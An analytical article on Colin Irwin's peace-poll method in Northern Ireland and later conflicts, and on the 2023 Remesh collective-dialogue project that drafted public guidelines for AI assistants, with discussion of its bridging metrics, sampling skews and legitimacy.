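# Colin Irwin: peace polls and collective dialogues for democratic AI policy

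## Who is Colin Irwin, and how does a peace poll work?

Colin Irwin is an English-born social scientist and a research fellow in politics at the University of Liverpool. For some thirty years he has run opinion surveys, which he calls peace polls, in societies at war or just out of one. The parties to the conflict draft and agree on the questions themselves, and the aim is to find a settlement that each community could accept. Irwin developed the method in Northern Ireland in the 1990s, during the negotiations that ended in the Belfast (Good Friday) Agreement of April 1998.

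In 2023 he joined a small team that wrote public guidelines for AI assistants with money from OpenAI. He came to the project through the United Nations, which had asked him to help it use AI in polling, as he recounted in a podcast interview, Sanity Check's *Colin Irwin* (2024). The task resembled his work on peace polls because rules for a chatbot that millions of people share, like the terms of a peace agreement, have to be tolerable to groups that disagree. An overall majority doesn't show that they are.

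### From the Arctic to Belfast

Irwin was a sailor, then an anthropologist, before he turned to polling. In the 1970s he sailed the Northwest Passage and crossed Arctic North America by dog team, according to the University of Kent's profile *Colin Irwin*. He took a doctorate at Syracuse University in 1984 with a dissertation on how the Inuit developed a society without war, then worked on land claims for Native organizations in Canada. The profile credits one of his reports with leading to a royal commission on Canada's First Peoples and to the land settlement that created the territory of Nunavut. This may overstate the report's influence, since Inuit organizations had been pressing for their own territory since the 1970s.

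Irwin says he took a way of making decisions from the Inuit. At one point in the land claims process, he told Sanity Check, 300 delegates from villages across the Arctic had to settle an important question, and 299 of them agreed. The meeting waited until the next day, when the last man, from Whale Cove, announced that he had changed his mind, and only then was there a decision. Irwin says that he and his colleagues later designed their Northern Ireland polls to measure this kind of consensus, by including every point of view on an issue in the question and looking for compromises. But their test is much weaker than the Inuit one, because it requires only a majority in each community, and up to half of either can still object.

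The other influence was a teacher, the methodologist Donald Campbell, who held that opponents of a government program should help to design its evaluation alongside its advocates. Campbell called this "adversarial stakeholder participation". Irwin applies the idea to enemies by having them help to design his polls.

Irwin moved to Queen's University Belfast in the late 1980s to study segregated schooling. At Lagan College, a school that took both Catholics and Protestants, he asked each child to name three best friends and mapped the answers. He reports in *Monitoring is easy. Positive change, however, is another matter* that friendships crossed the religious line most easily in classes that were close to half Catholic and half Protestant. In a 1996 survey he ran with two Belfast colleagues, 61% of respondents preferred mixed-religion schools. Irwin wrote in OpenGlobalRights' *Making peace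 through polls* that only 2% of children attended one in the mid-1990s, and that the political and religious establishment strongly opposed them. This gap led him to believe that a "silent majority" will usually compromise further than its leaders, and most of his later work rests on that belief.

### Drafting the questions

Northern Ireland's conflict set unionists, mostly Protestant, who wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, against nationalists, mostly Catholic, who wanted a united Ireland. Talks opened in 1996 at Stormont, outside Belfast, with the American senator George Mitchell in the chair. Several of the parties had ties to paramilitary groups, and some refused to speak to one another. Irwin (2001), in *How Public Opinion Polls Were Used in Support of the Northern Ireland Peace Process*, sets out how he got them to agree a questionnaire:

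1. He wrote to every party, inviting it to help design and run a poll.
2. Each party that accepted assigned a negotiator, who discussed methods, topics, timing and publication with him.
3. He sent all the negotiators a first draft, with a letter that summarized the parties' views and listed the contacts, so that they could talk to each other.
4. The parties asked for changes and additions. Each new draft carried the latest requests in its notes, and the drafts went round until they stopped changing much.
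5. He tested the questionnaire in the field for length and comprehension, while the parties named their last changes and the questions that could wait for a later poll.
6. The polling team made the final changes on the evidence of the test and sent everyone the result, with dates for the interviews and for publication. From then on no party could interfere. Each received the full statistics and was free to criticize them.

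The interviews took a few weeks, but the drafting often took months. The drafting was valuable partly because it was anonymous, so a negotiator could raise an option through a draft questionnaire without his party having to propose it. Irwin found party staff more useful for this than party leaders, who tended to repeat the official line. The British state archives hold his letter to a government community relations unit, Queen's University Belfast's *Public Opinion and the Northern Ireland "Talks"* (1997). In it, he reported having spoken with representatives of all ten parties elected to the Forum, the body from which the negotiators came.

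The Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust, an independent charity, paid for the polls because republicans distrusted anything the British state funded and unionists would not accept Irish state money. Independent funding also meant that, although the parties controlled the questions, a party that disliked the way a poll was going could not stop it. Irwin advises pollsters not to be afraid of polling, for a time, against the wishes of some parties.

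Irwin's best illustration of why ownership matters is a story about Ian Paisley, the leader of the hardline Democratic Unionist Party (DUP). Paisley rejected a proposal in the talks, saying his people could never accept it. Mitchell, who had a poll in front of him, replied that Paisley's people thought it was quite a good idea. When Paisley objected that it was the wrong question, Mitchell reminded him that he had agreed to it. Irwin told this story a quarter of a century later, and it must come from an early stage of the talks, since the DUP had left by the time they reached the substance of a settlement. The argument for ownership doesn't depend on the story, though. Politicians who had no hand in a poll can always dismiss its sample or its wording, and agreeing on the questions in advance takes away the easier excuse, which is to blame the wording.

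### The scale and the test

Most surveys in Northern Ireland had asked people what they wanted, and so had found two communities that wanted opposite things. With the parties, Irwin devised a five-point scale for rating each possible element of a settlement, and the parties agreed what the words meant:

- **Essential**: a necessary part of a lasting settlement, under any circumstances.
- **Desirable**: not essential, but a good idea that should go into practice.
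- **Acceptable**: not the respondent's choice, but something they could live with.
- **Tolerable**: not what the respondent wants, but something they would put up with as part of a lasting settlement.
- **Unacceptable**: out of the question, even as part of a lasting settlement.

The "tolerable" option separates people who dislike an idea from people who would wreck an agreement over it, while a yes-or-no question groups them together.

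Irwin then borrowed the talks' voting rule, sufficient consensus, under which a settlement needed a majority of unionists and a majority of nationalists. In a poll, an option was a potential winner if more than 50% of each community rated it tolerable or better. If more than 50% of either community rated it unacceptable, the negotiators had to drop it or trade it against something the other side found equally hard to accept. The polls generally used Protestants and Catholics as proxies for unionists and nationalists, which is only roughly accurate. In a March 1998 survey, 32% of Catholics described themselves as unionist, according to the online *Analysis of Voting in the May 22 Referendum*.

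A poll from February 2003 gives a worked example. It asked what to do about "on the runs", people whom the police still sought for crimes committed during the conflict. These are the percentages who called each option unacceptable, from figures that Irwin later republished:

| Option | Everyone | Protestants | Catholics | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesty for paramilitary fugitives | 44 | 59 | 29 | No |
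| Amnesty only after they account for what they did | 39 | 49 | 29 | Barely |
| Trial, then release on license | 37 | 43 | 32 | Yes |
| Same treatment for state offenders as for paramilitaries | 23 | 29 | 18 | Yes |

The plain amnesty would have passed an ordinary majority vote, since only 44% of the whole sample ruled it out, but it fails the test of sufficient consensus because 59% of Protestants ruled it out. The second option passes, but by a margin well inside the sampling error of a survey of 1,000 people. The last option passes easily. Only 15% of supporters of Sinn Féin, the republican party linked to the IRA, ruled it out, although by Irwin's account the party's leaders opposed it.

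One weakness of the test is that it counts a grudging "tolerable" the same as an "essential". Options that pass one at a time may also fail together. The Irish Times' *Timely survey springs surprise on prospects for a solution in North*, an early 1998 assessment of one of the polls, made this second point about the proposed bodies linking Northern Ireland with the Republic. Protestants could accept or tolerate such bodies dealing with tourism, or transport, or education, but might well balk at one that dealt with everything. Irwin therefore advises testing a whole settlement as a package before anyone signs it.

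Irwin says he included some plain yes-or-no questions to get a headline. One of them, "Do you want the Belfast Agreement to work?", got 93% Yes and made the front page of the *Belfast Telegraph*. Asking questions for that purpose is closer to campaigning than to measurement, and he has always been open that the polls were meant to help the talks succeed.

### What the polls asked, and what followed

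In his 2001 paper, Irwin covers eight polls, from April 1996 to May 2000, and says the parties agreed on the questions for seven of them. His later accounts count nine polls and eight agreed questionnaires because they add a poll from February 2003. *Devolution and the State of the Northern Ireland Peace Process* (Irwin, 2003) reports that interviewers for that poll again spoke to 1,000 people face to face. The exception in both counts is the first poll, which was pure research. The last column below gives Irwin's account of what happened after each poll, but the order of events doesn't by itself show that the polls caused what followed.

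| Poll | Subject | What came next |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Schools, housing, parades, policing | The parties in the talks agreed to join later polls |
| March 1997 | Conditions for entering the talks | The new Labour government let Sinn Féin in |
| September 1997 | Whether unionists should stay once Sinn Féin joined | The Ulster Unionists stayed |
| December 1997 | All the substantive issues | Most parties began to negotiate in earnest |
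| March 1998 | A complete settlement | The Belfast Agreement, then a referendum |
| February 1999 | Putting the agreement into effect | That summer's negotiations failed |
| October 1999 | The same, during a review under Mitchell | The parties agreed a step-by-step plan |
| May 2000 | New proposals on paramilitary weapons | The Ulster Unionists voted to rejoin a government with Sinn Féin |

In September 1997 the talks were close to collapse. The DUP and a smaller unionist party said they would not sit with Sinn Féin, and the larger, more moderate Ulster Unionist Party (UUP) said it would consult its grass roots before deciding whether to stay. If it had left, there would have been no unionists to negotiate with. In Irwin's poll, 93% of UUP supporters and 76% of DUP supporters wanted their party to remain, according to McKenna, Lynn and Melaugh in *Polls of Opinion and Attitude in Northern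 Ireland, 1973-2004*. The UUP stayed but refused to deal with Sinn Féin face to face, while the DUP left despite its supporters' wishes.

Other pollsters asked similar questions that season and found weaker support for staying in the talks. In August, 65% of UUP voters and 44% of DUP voters wanted their party to stay even if Sinn Féin joined. In another September poll, 56% of UUP voters thought their leaders should negotiate with Sinn Féin. The UUP leadership could have learned from any of these polls that its voters did not want a walkout, though Irwin's results showed this much more clearly.

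The December poll put more than 200 propositions to the public, after about a year of discussion with the parties. The Irish Times found more common ground in the results than expected, but also a direct conflict over the name and symbols of the police. It warned that a compromise Protestants could tolerate might not win over the UUP, and that one Catholics could tolerate might not win over the IRA.

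By March 1998 the DUP was outside the talks and Sinn Féin, though inside, was not actively negotiating. The seven remaining parties agreed a test package, and Irwin's interviewers put it to the public together with the alternatives that the DUP, its smaller ally and Sinn Féin preferred. Only the package had support across the communities, and 77% of respondents said they would vote Yes to it. The *Belfast Telegraph* published the result on March 31, the negotiators reached agreement on April 10, and Northern Ireland's voters approved the agreement by 71% to 29% on May 22.

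### How much difference the polls made

Irwin argues that the March poll let the parties sign without fear, because they already knew they could carry a referendum. He told The Conversation that the poll had come within one percentage point of the final vote, so the parties knew they "wouldn't be committing political suicide". His 2001 Irish Times article, *It's the Agreement, stupid*, contradicts the one-point figure, giving the March result as 77% and the referendum result as 71%. That six-point difference is about twice the expected sampling error. Two polls by others, in the last days of the campaign, did come within a point of the referendum result.

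The poll was less accurate on the split by community. In March, 74% of Protestants and 81% of Catholics said Yes. Officials counted the referendum as a single constituency, so nobody knows exactly how each community voted, but *The 1998 Referendum on The Agreement*, from CAIN, an online archive on the conflict, puts the Protestant Yes at 51 to 53% and the Catholic Yes at perhaps as much as 97%. If those estimates are close, Irwin's poll overstated Protestant support by some twenty points and understated Catholic support by about fifteen, and the two errors largely cancelled out in the total. Some of the difference must come from people changing their minds, because respondents in March saw an outline and two months of hard campaigning followed. The poll was right that both communities would produce a majority for Yes, which was what the negotiators most needed to know, though the Protestant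 majority was very small.

In an endorsement of Irwin's *The People's Peace Process in Northern Ireland* (2002), Mitchell wrote that running the polls with party negotiators "contributed significantly to the successful outcome of our efforts". Book endorsements tend to be generous, but few people were better placed to judge.

The archives show that the government read Irwin's poll as one source among several. On April 3, 1998, a week before the deal, a British official sent the Secretary of State's office a confidential review titled *Public Opinion* (Maccabe, 1998). It lists Irwin's poll beside one by the firm McCann Erickson and the first reports from focus groups. The only figure Maccabe took from Irwin was a warning that 76% of DUP supporters would vote No if their party opposed the deal. The memo also puts the share of unionists planning to vote for a settlement at 36%, less than half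 of Irwin's figure for Protestants, though the two questions may well have differed. The government would still have had polling figures without Irwin. *Possibility of a Public Opinion Poll* (Kyle, 1997) shows that officials had considered commissioning their own poll as early as July 1997.

It would not have had the same numbers, however. Most of the polls that predicted a Yes came after the signing, so they can't have reassured anyone beforehand. One was reported in The Irish Times' *Voters North and South likely to back peace deal, poll finds*, where 73% intended to vote for the agreement. The March poll was different because the negotiating parties had written the package themselves and saw the public's answer in print ten days before they had to decide. That could plausibly have influenced the talks, but whether it did is harder to tell, because nobody can rerun them without the poll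 and most of the detailed accounts of its effect are Irwin's. His own claims vary in strength. The evidence fits his 2001 statement that polls alone "can not bring about change" and can only assist better than his later claim in OpenGlobalRights that peace came by giving the silent majority a seat at the table.

### After Northern Ireland

Irwin later reduced the method to three rules, set out in his 2009 *Public Opinion, Public Diplomacy and Peace Making*: all the parties draft and agree on all the questions, all the communities answer all the questions, and the pollster publishes all the results. With funding from charities, NGOs and governments, he took the method to Macedonia in 2002, Bosnia and Herzegovina in 2004, Serbia and Kosovo in 2005, Kashmir in 2007 and 2008, Sri Lanka from 2008, Syria in 2014 and Cyprus in 2016 and 2017. He also polled Israelis and Palestinians during this period.

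The questions often revealed room for compromise. In Kosovo, 96% of Albanians found integration into Serbia unacceptable and 97% of Serbs rejected union with Albania. Yet more than 80% of the Albanians and more than 70% of the Serbs said the constitution mattered less to them than living there safely, with a choice of citizenship and no discrimination. Walter Kemp of the International Peace Institute reports these figures in *The People's Peace* (2012), his review of Irwin's second book for The Global Observatory. In Kashmir, too, people could accept several arrangements, including autonomy, when they had more options than India or Pakistan.

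Most of the polls were not followed by settlements. In Sri Lanka, Irwin worked with an all-party committee to test proposals for a new constitution, with Norwegian support, but the government ended the war in May 2009 by defeating the Tamil Tigers. Cyprus is still divided. In Syria, Irwin wrote, "political intrigues have defeated me". Kemp accepts that the polls helped in Northern Ireland, but noted that political elites in Kashmir and Sri Lanka had shown little interest. He found Irwin's suggestion that more attention to polling could have resolved such crises "hard to prove".

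Irwin argues that the polls always found the solution, and that peace came where leaders acted on it and failed where they didn't. By that account, no outcome could count against the method. A more modest reading is that a peace poll can show negotiators a deal their publics would tolerate, but is of little use to leaders who don't want one. In Northern Ireland, the chairman used the results, the parties wanted an agreement, and a coming referendum gave every party a reason to care what voters would accept. Few of the later conflicts had all three conditions.

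Irwin's own remedy is more polling. He told The Conversation that it should happen "in every conflict all the time", so that the world knows what deal the people on each side would accept. According to Blackwell's synopsis, a recent edition of his book proposes a global program of such polling. Publishing the results regularly would at least make it harder for leaders to claim that their people reject any compromise. He sees money as the obstacle. He estimates that a good sample of the whole world costs about $1 million, and in his account, his fellow pollsters earn far more from clients at war than anyone will pay for peace. On Sanity Check, Irwin said he did not yet have an answer to how such polling might become normal.

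## How did the Remesh team turn public opinion into rules for AI assistants?

In a peace poll, politicians write the options and the public rates them. In the process Irwin helped design in 2023, members of the public wrote the options as well as rating them, and software found the ones with support in every group. The aim was a short list of rules for AI assistants such as ChatGPT that Americans of different ages, religions and parties could all support.

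### The program and the team

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched its Democratic Inputs to AI program in May 2023. Its nonprofit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratically deciding what rules AI systems should follow, within the law. The announcement, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), described a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and reaches a decision transparently. Each team had to involve at least 500 people and report by October 20. OpenAI did not intend the results to be binding, and it told applicants that it cared more about better methods for answering its policy questions than about the answers themselves.

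OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. A committee of OpenAI staff and outside experts picked the ten winners.

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) lists the roles of the four members of Irwin's team. Andrew Konya, co-founder and chief scientist of Remesh, built the AI tools. Konya, Irwin and Lisa Schirch, a professor of peace studies at the University of Notre Dame, designed and tested the process. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation advised on design and implementation, and also advised OpenAI's program. The paper's credits don't show which parts of the design were Irwin's.

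### How a collective dialogue works

The team gathered opinions through collective dialogues on Remesh, an online platform that the UN had already used in several conflicts. Participants first answer questions about themselves and read some background. The moderator then asks an open question, such as how an AI assistant should handle requests for vaccine information when experts disagree. Everyone types an answer, then votes on some of the other participants' answers, both by agreeing or disagreeing with a single answer and by choosing the better of a pair.

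Ovadya (2023) points out in *'Generative CI' through Collective Response Systems* that a single round like this draws out only gut opinions. The process becomes a dialogue when the moderator uses the results to ask another question. In Ovadya's example, 5,000 residents of a city name the biggest challenge facing its schools, and the moderator then asks them how to solve the challenge that best represents the group's answers.

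The team used two dialogue formats. In a live dialogue, everyone takes part at once, and each round lasts a few minutes. Participants see what share of the group agreed with them, and the moderator can depart from the script to follow up on something unexpected. In the other format, the dialogue stays open and people join when they like. This is easier to organize, but participants see only the answers of those who came before them, not the results.

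### Estimating the missing votes

If 300 people each write one answer to a question, having everyone vote on every answer would take 90,000 votes. Nobody will read 300 answers, so Remesh collects a few votes from each person and estimates the rest with a statistical model. The team calls this elicitation inference.

*Faster Peace via Inclusivity* (Bilich, Masood and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version from 2019. The model gives each pair of participant *i* and answer *j* a score, m_ij. The probability that the participant agrees with the answer is σ(m_ij + b_i), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability and b_i allows for some people agreeing more readily than others. The probability that the participant prefers answer *j* to answer *k* is σ(m_ij − m_ik). The software fits the scores to the votes it has, on the assumption that a few underlying patterns of opinion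 explain most of them. People who voted alike on the answers they saw therefore tend to get similar predictions for those they didn't see.

Bilich and colleagues tried this on about 110 online crowdworkers, with harmless questions about topics such as their free time. In four minutes, a typical question drew 136 answers, 1,537 agreement votes and 1,453 paired choices. The agreement votes were roughly a tenth of the 15,000 or so needed for everyone to vote on every answer. With around 15 votes per person of either kind, the model correctly predicted 70 to 80% of the votes that the researchers had held back. Estimates for the whole group were more precise, because errors about individuals partly cancel out. The researchers put the standard deviation of these estimates at 1.5 percentage points, but they calculated it from the model rather than by comparing the estimates with a complete vote.

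By 2023 Remesh had added a language model, which uses the wording of the answers as well as the votes. Konya, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment*, found that with this combination the number of votes needed from each person stayed constant as the numbers of people and answers grew. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, gave its reported accuracy as 75 to 80%.

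Accuracy on individual votes may be the wrong measure for models that predict votes. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (2026) tested a wide range of these models, and some with high accuracy still substantially distorted the pattern of consensus and the preferences of particular social groups. This is a concern for Konya's team because their method depends on finding the group that agrees least with each answer, so one bad estimate can decide where an answer ranks.

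### From answers to a draft

The Remesh team developed each set of policy guidelines in five steps: learning the public's views, drafting, revision by experts, revision by the public, and evaluation. To learn the public's views, the team recruited 250 to 300 Americans through Prolific, a site that finds paid participants for research, and balanced the sample against census figures. In a collective dialogue, participants learned about AI assistants and the policy issue, discussed it, and proposed what the assistants should do.

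To start the draft, software ranked the answers to each question by bridging agreement, the lowest level of agreement in any of the groups compared. If a_ij is the share of group *j* that agrees with answer *i*, and there are N groups, then

b_i = min(a_i1, a_i2, ..., a_iN)

The groups were based on age, gender, religion, race and political party. Sorting the answers by b_i, highest first, is a simple form of bridging-based ranking.

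In the vaccine dialogue, an estimated 55% of the 273 participants agreed that the assistant should give all available information and refer people to the CDC, the US public health agency. The same share agreed that it should explain that there is a debate and set out the arguments. Support for the CDC answer fell to 46% among the youngest participants, while support for the debate answer was at least 51% in each of seven groups by age, religion and gender, so the debate answer ranks higher by lowest group support. A third answer, that the assistant should avoid the topic altogether, had the same overall support and the same minimum as the debate answer. Either a fair number of people agreed with two incompatible proposals, or the model's estimates were too imprecise to separate them. The draft drew only on the top-ranked answers, so middling ones like these may not have been used.

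Konya and his co-authors took the idea of looking for common ground from peace negotiations, though they don't compare their measure with Irwin's test of sufficient consensus. The two are similar because both judge a statement by its support in the group that likes it least. But a peace poll requires 50% support in each community, while the ranking has no minimum. Revel and Pénigaud give the example of one statement that 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve, and another with 30% and 35%. The second ranks higher because its lowest support is 30% rather than 10%, but both would fail in a peace poll. If the parties agreed on nothing else, a statement approved by 1% of each party would rank first.

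Konya, Thorburn and colleagues added a threshold in a later project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, described in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025). They selected answers whose bridging agreement exceeded it. With many demographic splits, a single wrong prediction about one small group can exclude a good answer, so they also used a second method to recover such answers.

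### One clause through the pipeline

OpenAI's language model GPT-4 turned the top answers into rules. It was given one prompt to summarize the ideas and another to write clauses, with two well-written examples to imitate. The software then matched each clause with the participant's answer that best supported it, and GPT-4 scored how strongly that answer implied the clause, from 0 to 1. The clause's justification score was this entailment score multiplied by the answer's bridging agreement.

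Under one draft clause on vaccines, the assistant should link to reputable medical sources and peer-reviewed studies. The clause was based on a narrower answer from a participant, who wrote that if a user clearly meant to make a health decision, the assistant should prioritize reputable medical sources and stress the importance of consulting a professional. The lowest agreement with this answer in any group was 60%, and GPT-4 scored how well the answer supported the clause at 0.8, so the justification score was 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

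That figure is the 60% reduced by a fifth because the clause no longer matched what people had agreed to. It left out the condition about health decisions and added the links and the studies. GPT-4 estimated how large the reduction should be, and nobody had yet voted on the clause itself, so the figure isn't a share of people.

The pipeline typically produced 30 to 40 clauses. The team read them in order of score, alongside the supporting answers, and chose 7 to 15 that were varied, coherent and well supported. This gave Konya, Irwin and Schirch a good deal of discretion over what went into a draft.

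### Other ways of weighing the groups

Konya and colleagues accept that taking the minimum is a narrow idea of consensus. It ignores the size of the groups, and the least agreeable one settles everything. In an appendix they offer a more flexible formula, which they did not use in the three runs:

R_i = Σ_j (w_ij × a_ij) / Σ_j w_ij, where w_ij = e^(α(b_i − a_ij)) × s_j^β

This is a weighted average of the groups' agreement. Here s_j is group *j*'s share of the population, β controls how much size counts, and α controls how much extra weight goes to the groups that agree least. Suppose an answer gets 0.8 agreement from a group with 70% of the population and 0.5 from a group with the other 30%. The table compares it with another answer that gets 0.6 from both groups.

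| Setting | Meaning | Divided answer | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0, β = 1 | Overall agreement | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| α = 0, β = ½ | Groups count by the square root of their size | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| α = 5, β = 0 | Size ignored, extra weight for the less agreeable | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| α → ∞, β = 0 | Minimum only | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The divided answer wins under the first two settings and loses under the others. The right setting depends on how much a majority should give up to keep a minority's support, and Konya and colleagues do not settle that question.

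The formula also scores answers one at a time, with no check on whether the chosen set covers everybody. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, compared several selection methods on real Remesh data, and none was best on every democratic criterion. They warn that looking for consensus can erase minority views. One safeguard they consider is "justified representation". When *k* answers are chosen for *n* participants, any group of at least *n/k* people who all approve the same answer must include at least one person who approves something in the chosen set. With 300 participants and ten places, this gives some protection to any group of 30 who approve the same answer.

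Bridging agreement protects only the groups that the team has named in advance. OpenAI reported that every session included a few people who felt strongly that it was always wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions. Their objection hardly lowers the minimum unless they are concentrated in one demographic group.

### Revision and the final vote

The team used personal contacts to find its experts, who included doctors and medical researchers, AI policy specialists, UN staff and people who had taken part in earlier bipartisan dialogues about vaccines. The draft medical guidelines referred to "trusted sources" without defining them, and the doctors wanted the AI to have guidance on choosing the best. The team added a clause with the doctors' ranking, which puts guidelines from medical societies first, followed by meta-analyses (which pool the results of many studies), single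 randomized trials, observational studies and, last, doctors' opinions.

This clause got 64% in the final vote, the second-lowest of the eleven in the medical guidelines. The same ranking got 73% in the vaccine guidelines, where the text also explained that the experts behind society guidelines had reviewed all the research.

For the public revision, a new group of 250 to 300 people read the guidelines, described their concerns and gave reasons for and against supporting them. The team edited the guidelines in response. It also collected the most widely shared reasons on each side into a "citizens' statement", so that the final voters would see objections as well as the guidelines.

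Those voters were another 1,000 Americans, who judged each clause and then the whole policy. According to OpenAI, the final vote was one of the steps that did not use AI. Errors in elicitation inference could therefore affect which ideas reached the draft, but not the support the team reported for the result. In these last dialogues, the team asked people for their overall view of the policy before and after they went through the clauses, and support was higher afterwards every time.

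GPT-4 also compared every clause with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It found no conflicts, and rated 13 to 27% of the pairings as consistent and the rest as neutral. The test was undemanding, because few of the clauses involve anything close to a human rights dispute.

### What people agreed on

The team ran the process three times in 2023. Each run took about two weeks and gathered around 5,000 written answers and nearly 100,000 votes. At a September demo day, the team estimated that similar work might take six months in a peacekeeping setting (transcript in OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI*, 2023). In the table, bridging support is the lowest level of support that any demographic group gave the finished guidelines.

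| Guidelines | Recruits | Recruitment cost | Overall support | Bridging support | Least supportive groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 1,500 | $12,000 | 75% | 70% | Women, Black people, the nonreligious, people with no more than high school |
| Wars and conflicts | 1,600 | $9,651 | 81% | 75% | Religious non-Christians |
| Vaccines | 1,600 | $9,544 | 78% | 72% | Republicans |

The costs cover recruiting participants but not the team's own time. Some groups had little more than 100 members, so the sampling error is up to nine points either way, and the differences in bridging support between the three sets mean little. All three sets would still clear Irwin's 50% mark in every group. The question was also stricter than Irwin's, since participants said they supported the guidelines, not just that they could tolerate them.

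Many of the clauses are cautious. Under the medical guidelines, an assistant should send people in an emergency to the emergency services and always make clear that it isn't a doctor. Another clause begins "Do not diagnose fatal conditions or suggest a user may be dying," with an exception for emergencies. The war guidelines bar assistants from producing anything that mimics credible news or evidence about a conflict (91% support) and from revealing personal details that could put someone in danger (94%). All three sets of guidelines open with a clause calling for regular updates, which averaged 85% support.

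The team deliberately chose vaccines as a hard case. At the demo day it had said that its early success might only mean it had picked an uncontroversial subject. On medical advice, 78% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 74% of Republicans had been in favor. On vaccines, the figures were 87%, 76% and 72%. The gap between Democrats and Republicans grew from 4 points to 15, but Republican support fell by only 2 points.

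Most of the clauses concern how an assistant should behave, so support for them doesn't show agreement about vaccines. They have it link to its sources, admit its limits and suggest seeing a medical professional, and the clause on seeing a professional got 94% support. Other clauses offer something to each side. One has the assistant explain how vaccines met safety standards (83%), and another has it answer questions about possible harms with data (86%). The least popular clause, at 64%, has the assistant offer a range of evidence and no definitive answer when there is no medical consensus. The guidelines don't define when consensus is absent, although people arguing about vaccines often disagree on that. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that rules ready for direct use would need clearer definitions and more careful handling of such cases.

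## Were the guidelines legitimate public input?

All three sets of guidelines got at least 70% support in every group that the Remesh team compared. Whether that makes them legitimate public input depends on the meaning of "legitimate", which can refer to at least three things. The first is representation, meaning that the participants resemble the public. The second is fair procedure, meaning that participants know enough about the issue to have an opinion and the organizers don't steer the result. The third is influence, meaning that the result binds or at least sways the decision-maker. A process can have one of these without the others. For example, a company could run a perfect vote and ignore the result. The 2023 project did fairly well on representation, less well on procedure, and worst on influence.

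### Did the participants resemble the public?

Konya and colleagues balanced their samples against census figures and published an appendix showing where this hadn't worked. In the final vote on medical advice, Hispanic people were 7% of the sample but 19% of the population, and Protestants were 32% of the sample but 46% of the team's baseline. The sample also had too many nonreligious people and too many people whose education had ended with high school.

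The most serious skew was in attitudes to AI. In the medical sample, 31% were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 10% in a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center. The enthusiasts also liked the guidelines much more than the worriers did (all figures are percentages):

| Attitude to AI | Share in Pew's survey | Share in the sample | Support the guidelines | Unsure | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
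| Mainly excited | 10 | 31 | 87 | 8 | 5 |
| Evenly split | 36 | 43 | 78 | 13 | 9 |
| Mainly concerned | 52 | 26 | 54 | 19 | 27 |

To correct for this, multiply each group's support by its share of the public instead of its share of the sample. With the sample's shares, the sum gives the reported result:

(0.31 × 87) + (0.43 × 78) + (0.26 × 54) ≈ 75

With Pew's shares, it gives

(0.10 × 87) + (0.36 × 78) + (0.52 × 54) ≈ 65

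Pew's shares add up to only 98%, so this figure has to be divided by 0.98, which brings it to about 66%. Opposition rises from 12% to 18%.

Konya and colleagues raise this problem and say that true support could be as much as 10% lower in the most skewed case, which was this one, if Pew's figures are accurate and still current and if attitude to AI is the only thing that needs correcting. But the sample was skewed in other ways too, and some of those skews lowered measured support. It had too many people with no education beyond high school and too many nonreligious people, and both groups were less keen on the medical guidelines than average. Reweighting by education alone, or by religion alone, raises support to about 76%. These corrections can't simply be added together, because the traits overlap, but a fair guess is that real support is in the high sixties, which is still a clear majority.

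The skew does more to weaken the claim that the guidelines bridge social divides. The team measured bridging support across demographic groups and political parties, but not across attitudes to AI, an obvious division to check for a policy about AI. Including it lowers bridging support for the medical guidelines from 70% to 54%, and the group with 54% support makes up about half the country. Only about 250 of the final voters belonged to that group, so the margin of error is around six points and the group's real support could be below half. But only 27% of the group opposed the guidelines, so the guidelines would probably still pass Irwin's more lenient test. The team published no such breakdown for the guidelines on wars or vaccines, though those samples were about equally enthusiastic about AI.

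The team wanted at least 100 people in each group it compared. The final sample had only about 70 Hispanic people, so the team counted them under "Other", and the published figures don't show whether Hispanic Americans supported the guidelines. Groups that only just reached 100 have the nine-point sampling error already mentioned (1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.09).

The lowest of many noisy figures also tends to understate the true minimum. If 19 separate groups of 300 people each had true support of exactly 75%, the lowest result would average about 70% by chance. The team compared 19 groups, though they overlapped and varied in size, so real support in the least supportive group may be somewhat higher than reported. For the medical guidelines the effect is probably small. Women were among the four groups at 70%, and they made up half the sample, so the error on their figure is only about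 four points.

Other teams in the program had similar trouble. OpenAI reported in January 2024 that some had found online recruits unusually optimistic about AI, and that most had struggled to reach people with poor internet access. Konya and colleagues accept that their process suits only populations that are mostly online and comfortable with technology.

Irwin is relaxed about sample quality. He told Sanity Check that during the Brexit debate he spent about £100 using Google to poll people on possible compromises. If anyone disliked the sample, he said, they could give him a couple of thousand pounds for a better one. A cheap poll is a reasonable way to start a debate, but rules for a product with hundreds of millions of users need firmer evidence.

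### Was the procedure fair and informed?

Konya, Irwin and Schirch chose the clauses for each first draft and found experts among their own contacts. They also decided how to explain the issue, what to ask, which criticisms to act on and which arguments the final voters would see. Any of these decisions could tilt the result on a subject like vaccines, even if nobody intended it.

The team concedes in its paper that "biased or ignorant facilitators" could harm the legitimacy of the process. It suggests standardizing or automating more of the decisions, overseeing the facilitators properly and being very open about what they do. The team published its code and data, which lets outsiders check the numbers, but this doesn't show how different the guidelines would have been with other facilitators. The team could have tested that by giving the same ranked clauses to two independent groups of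 facilitators and comparing their drafts.

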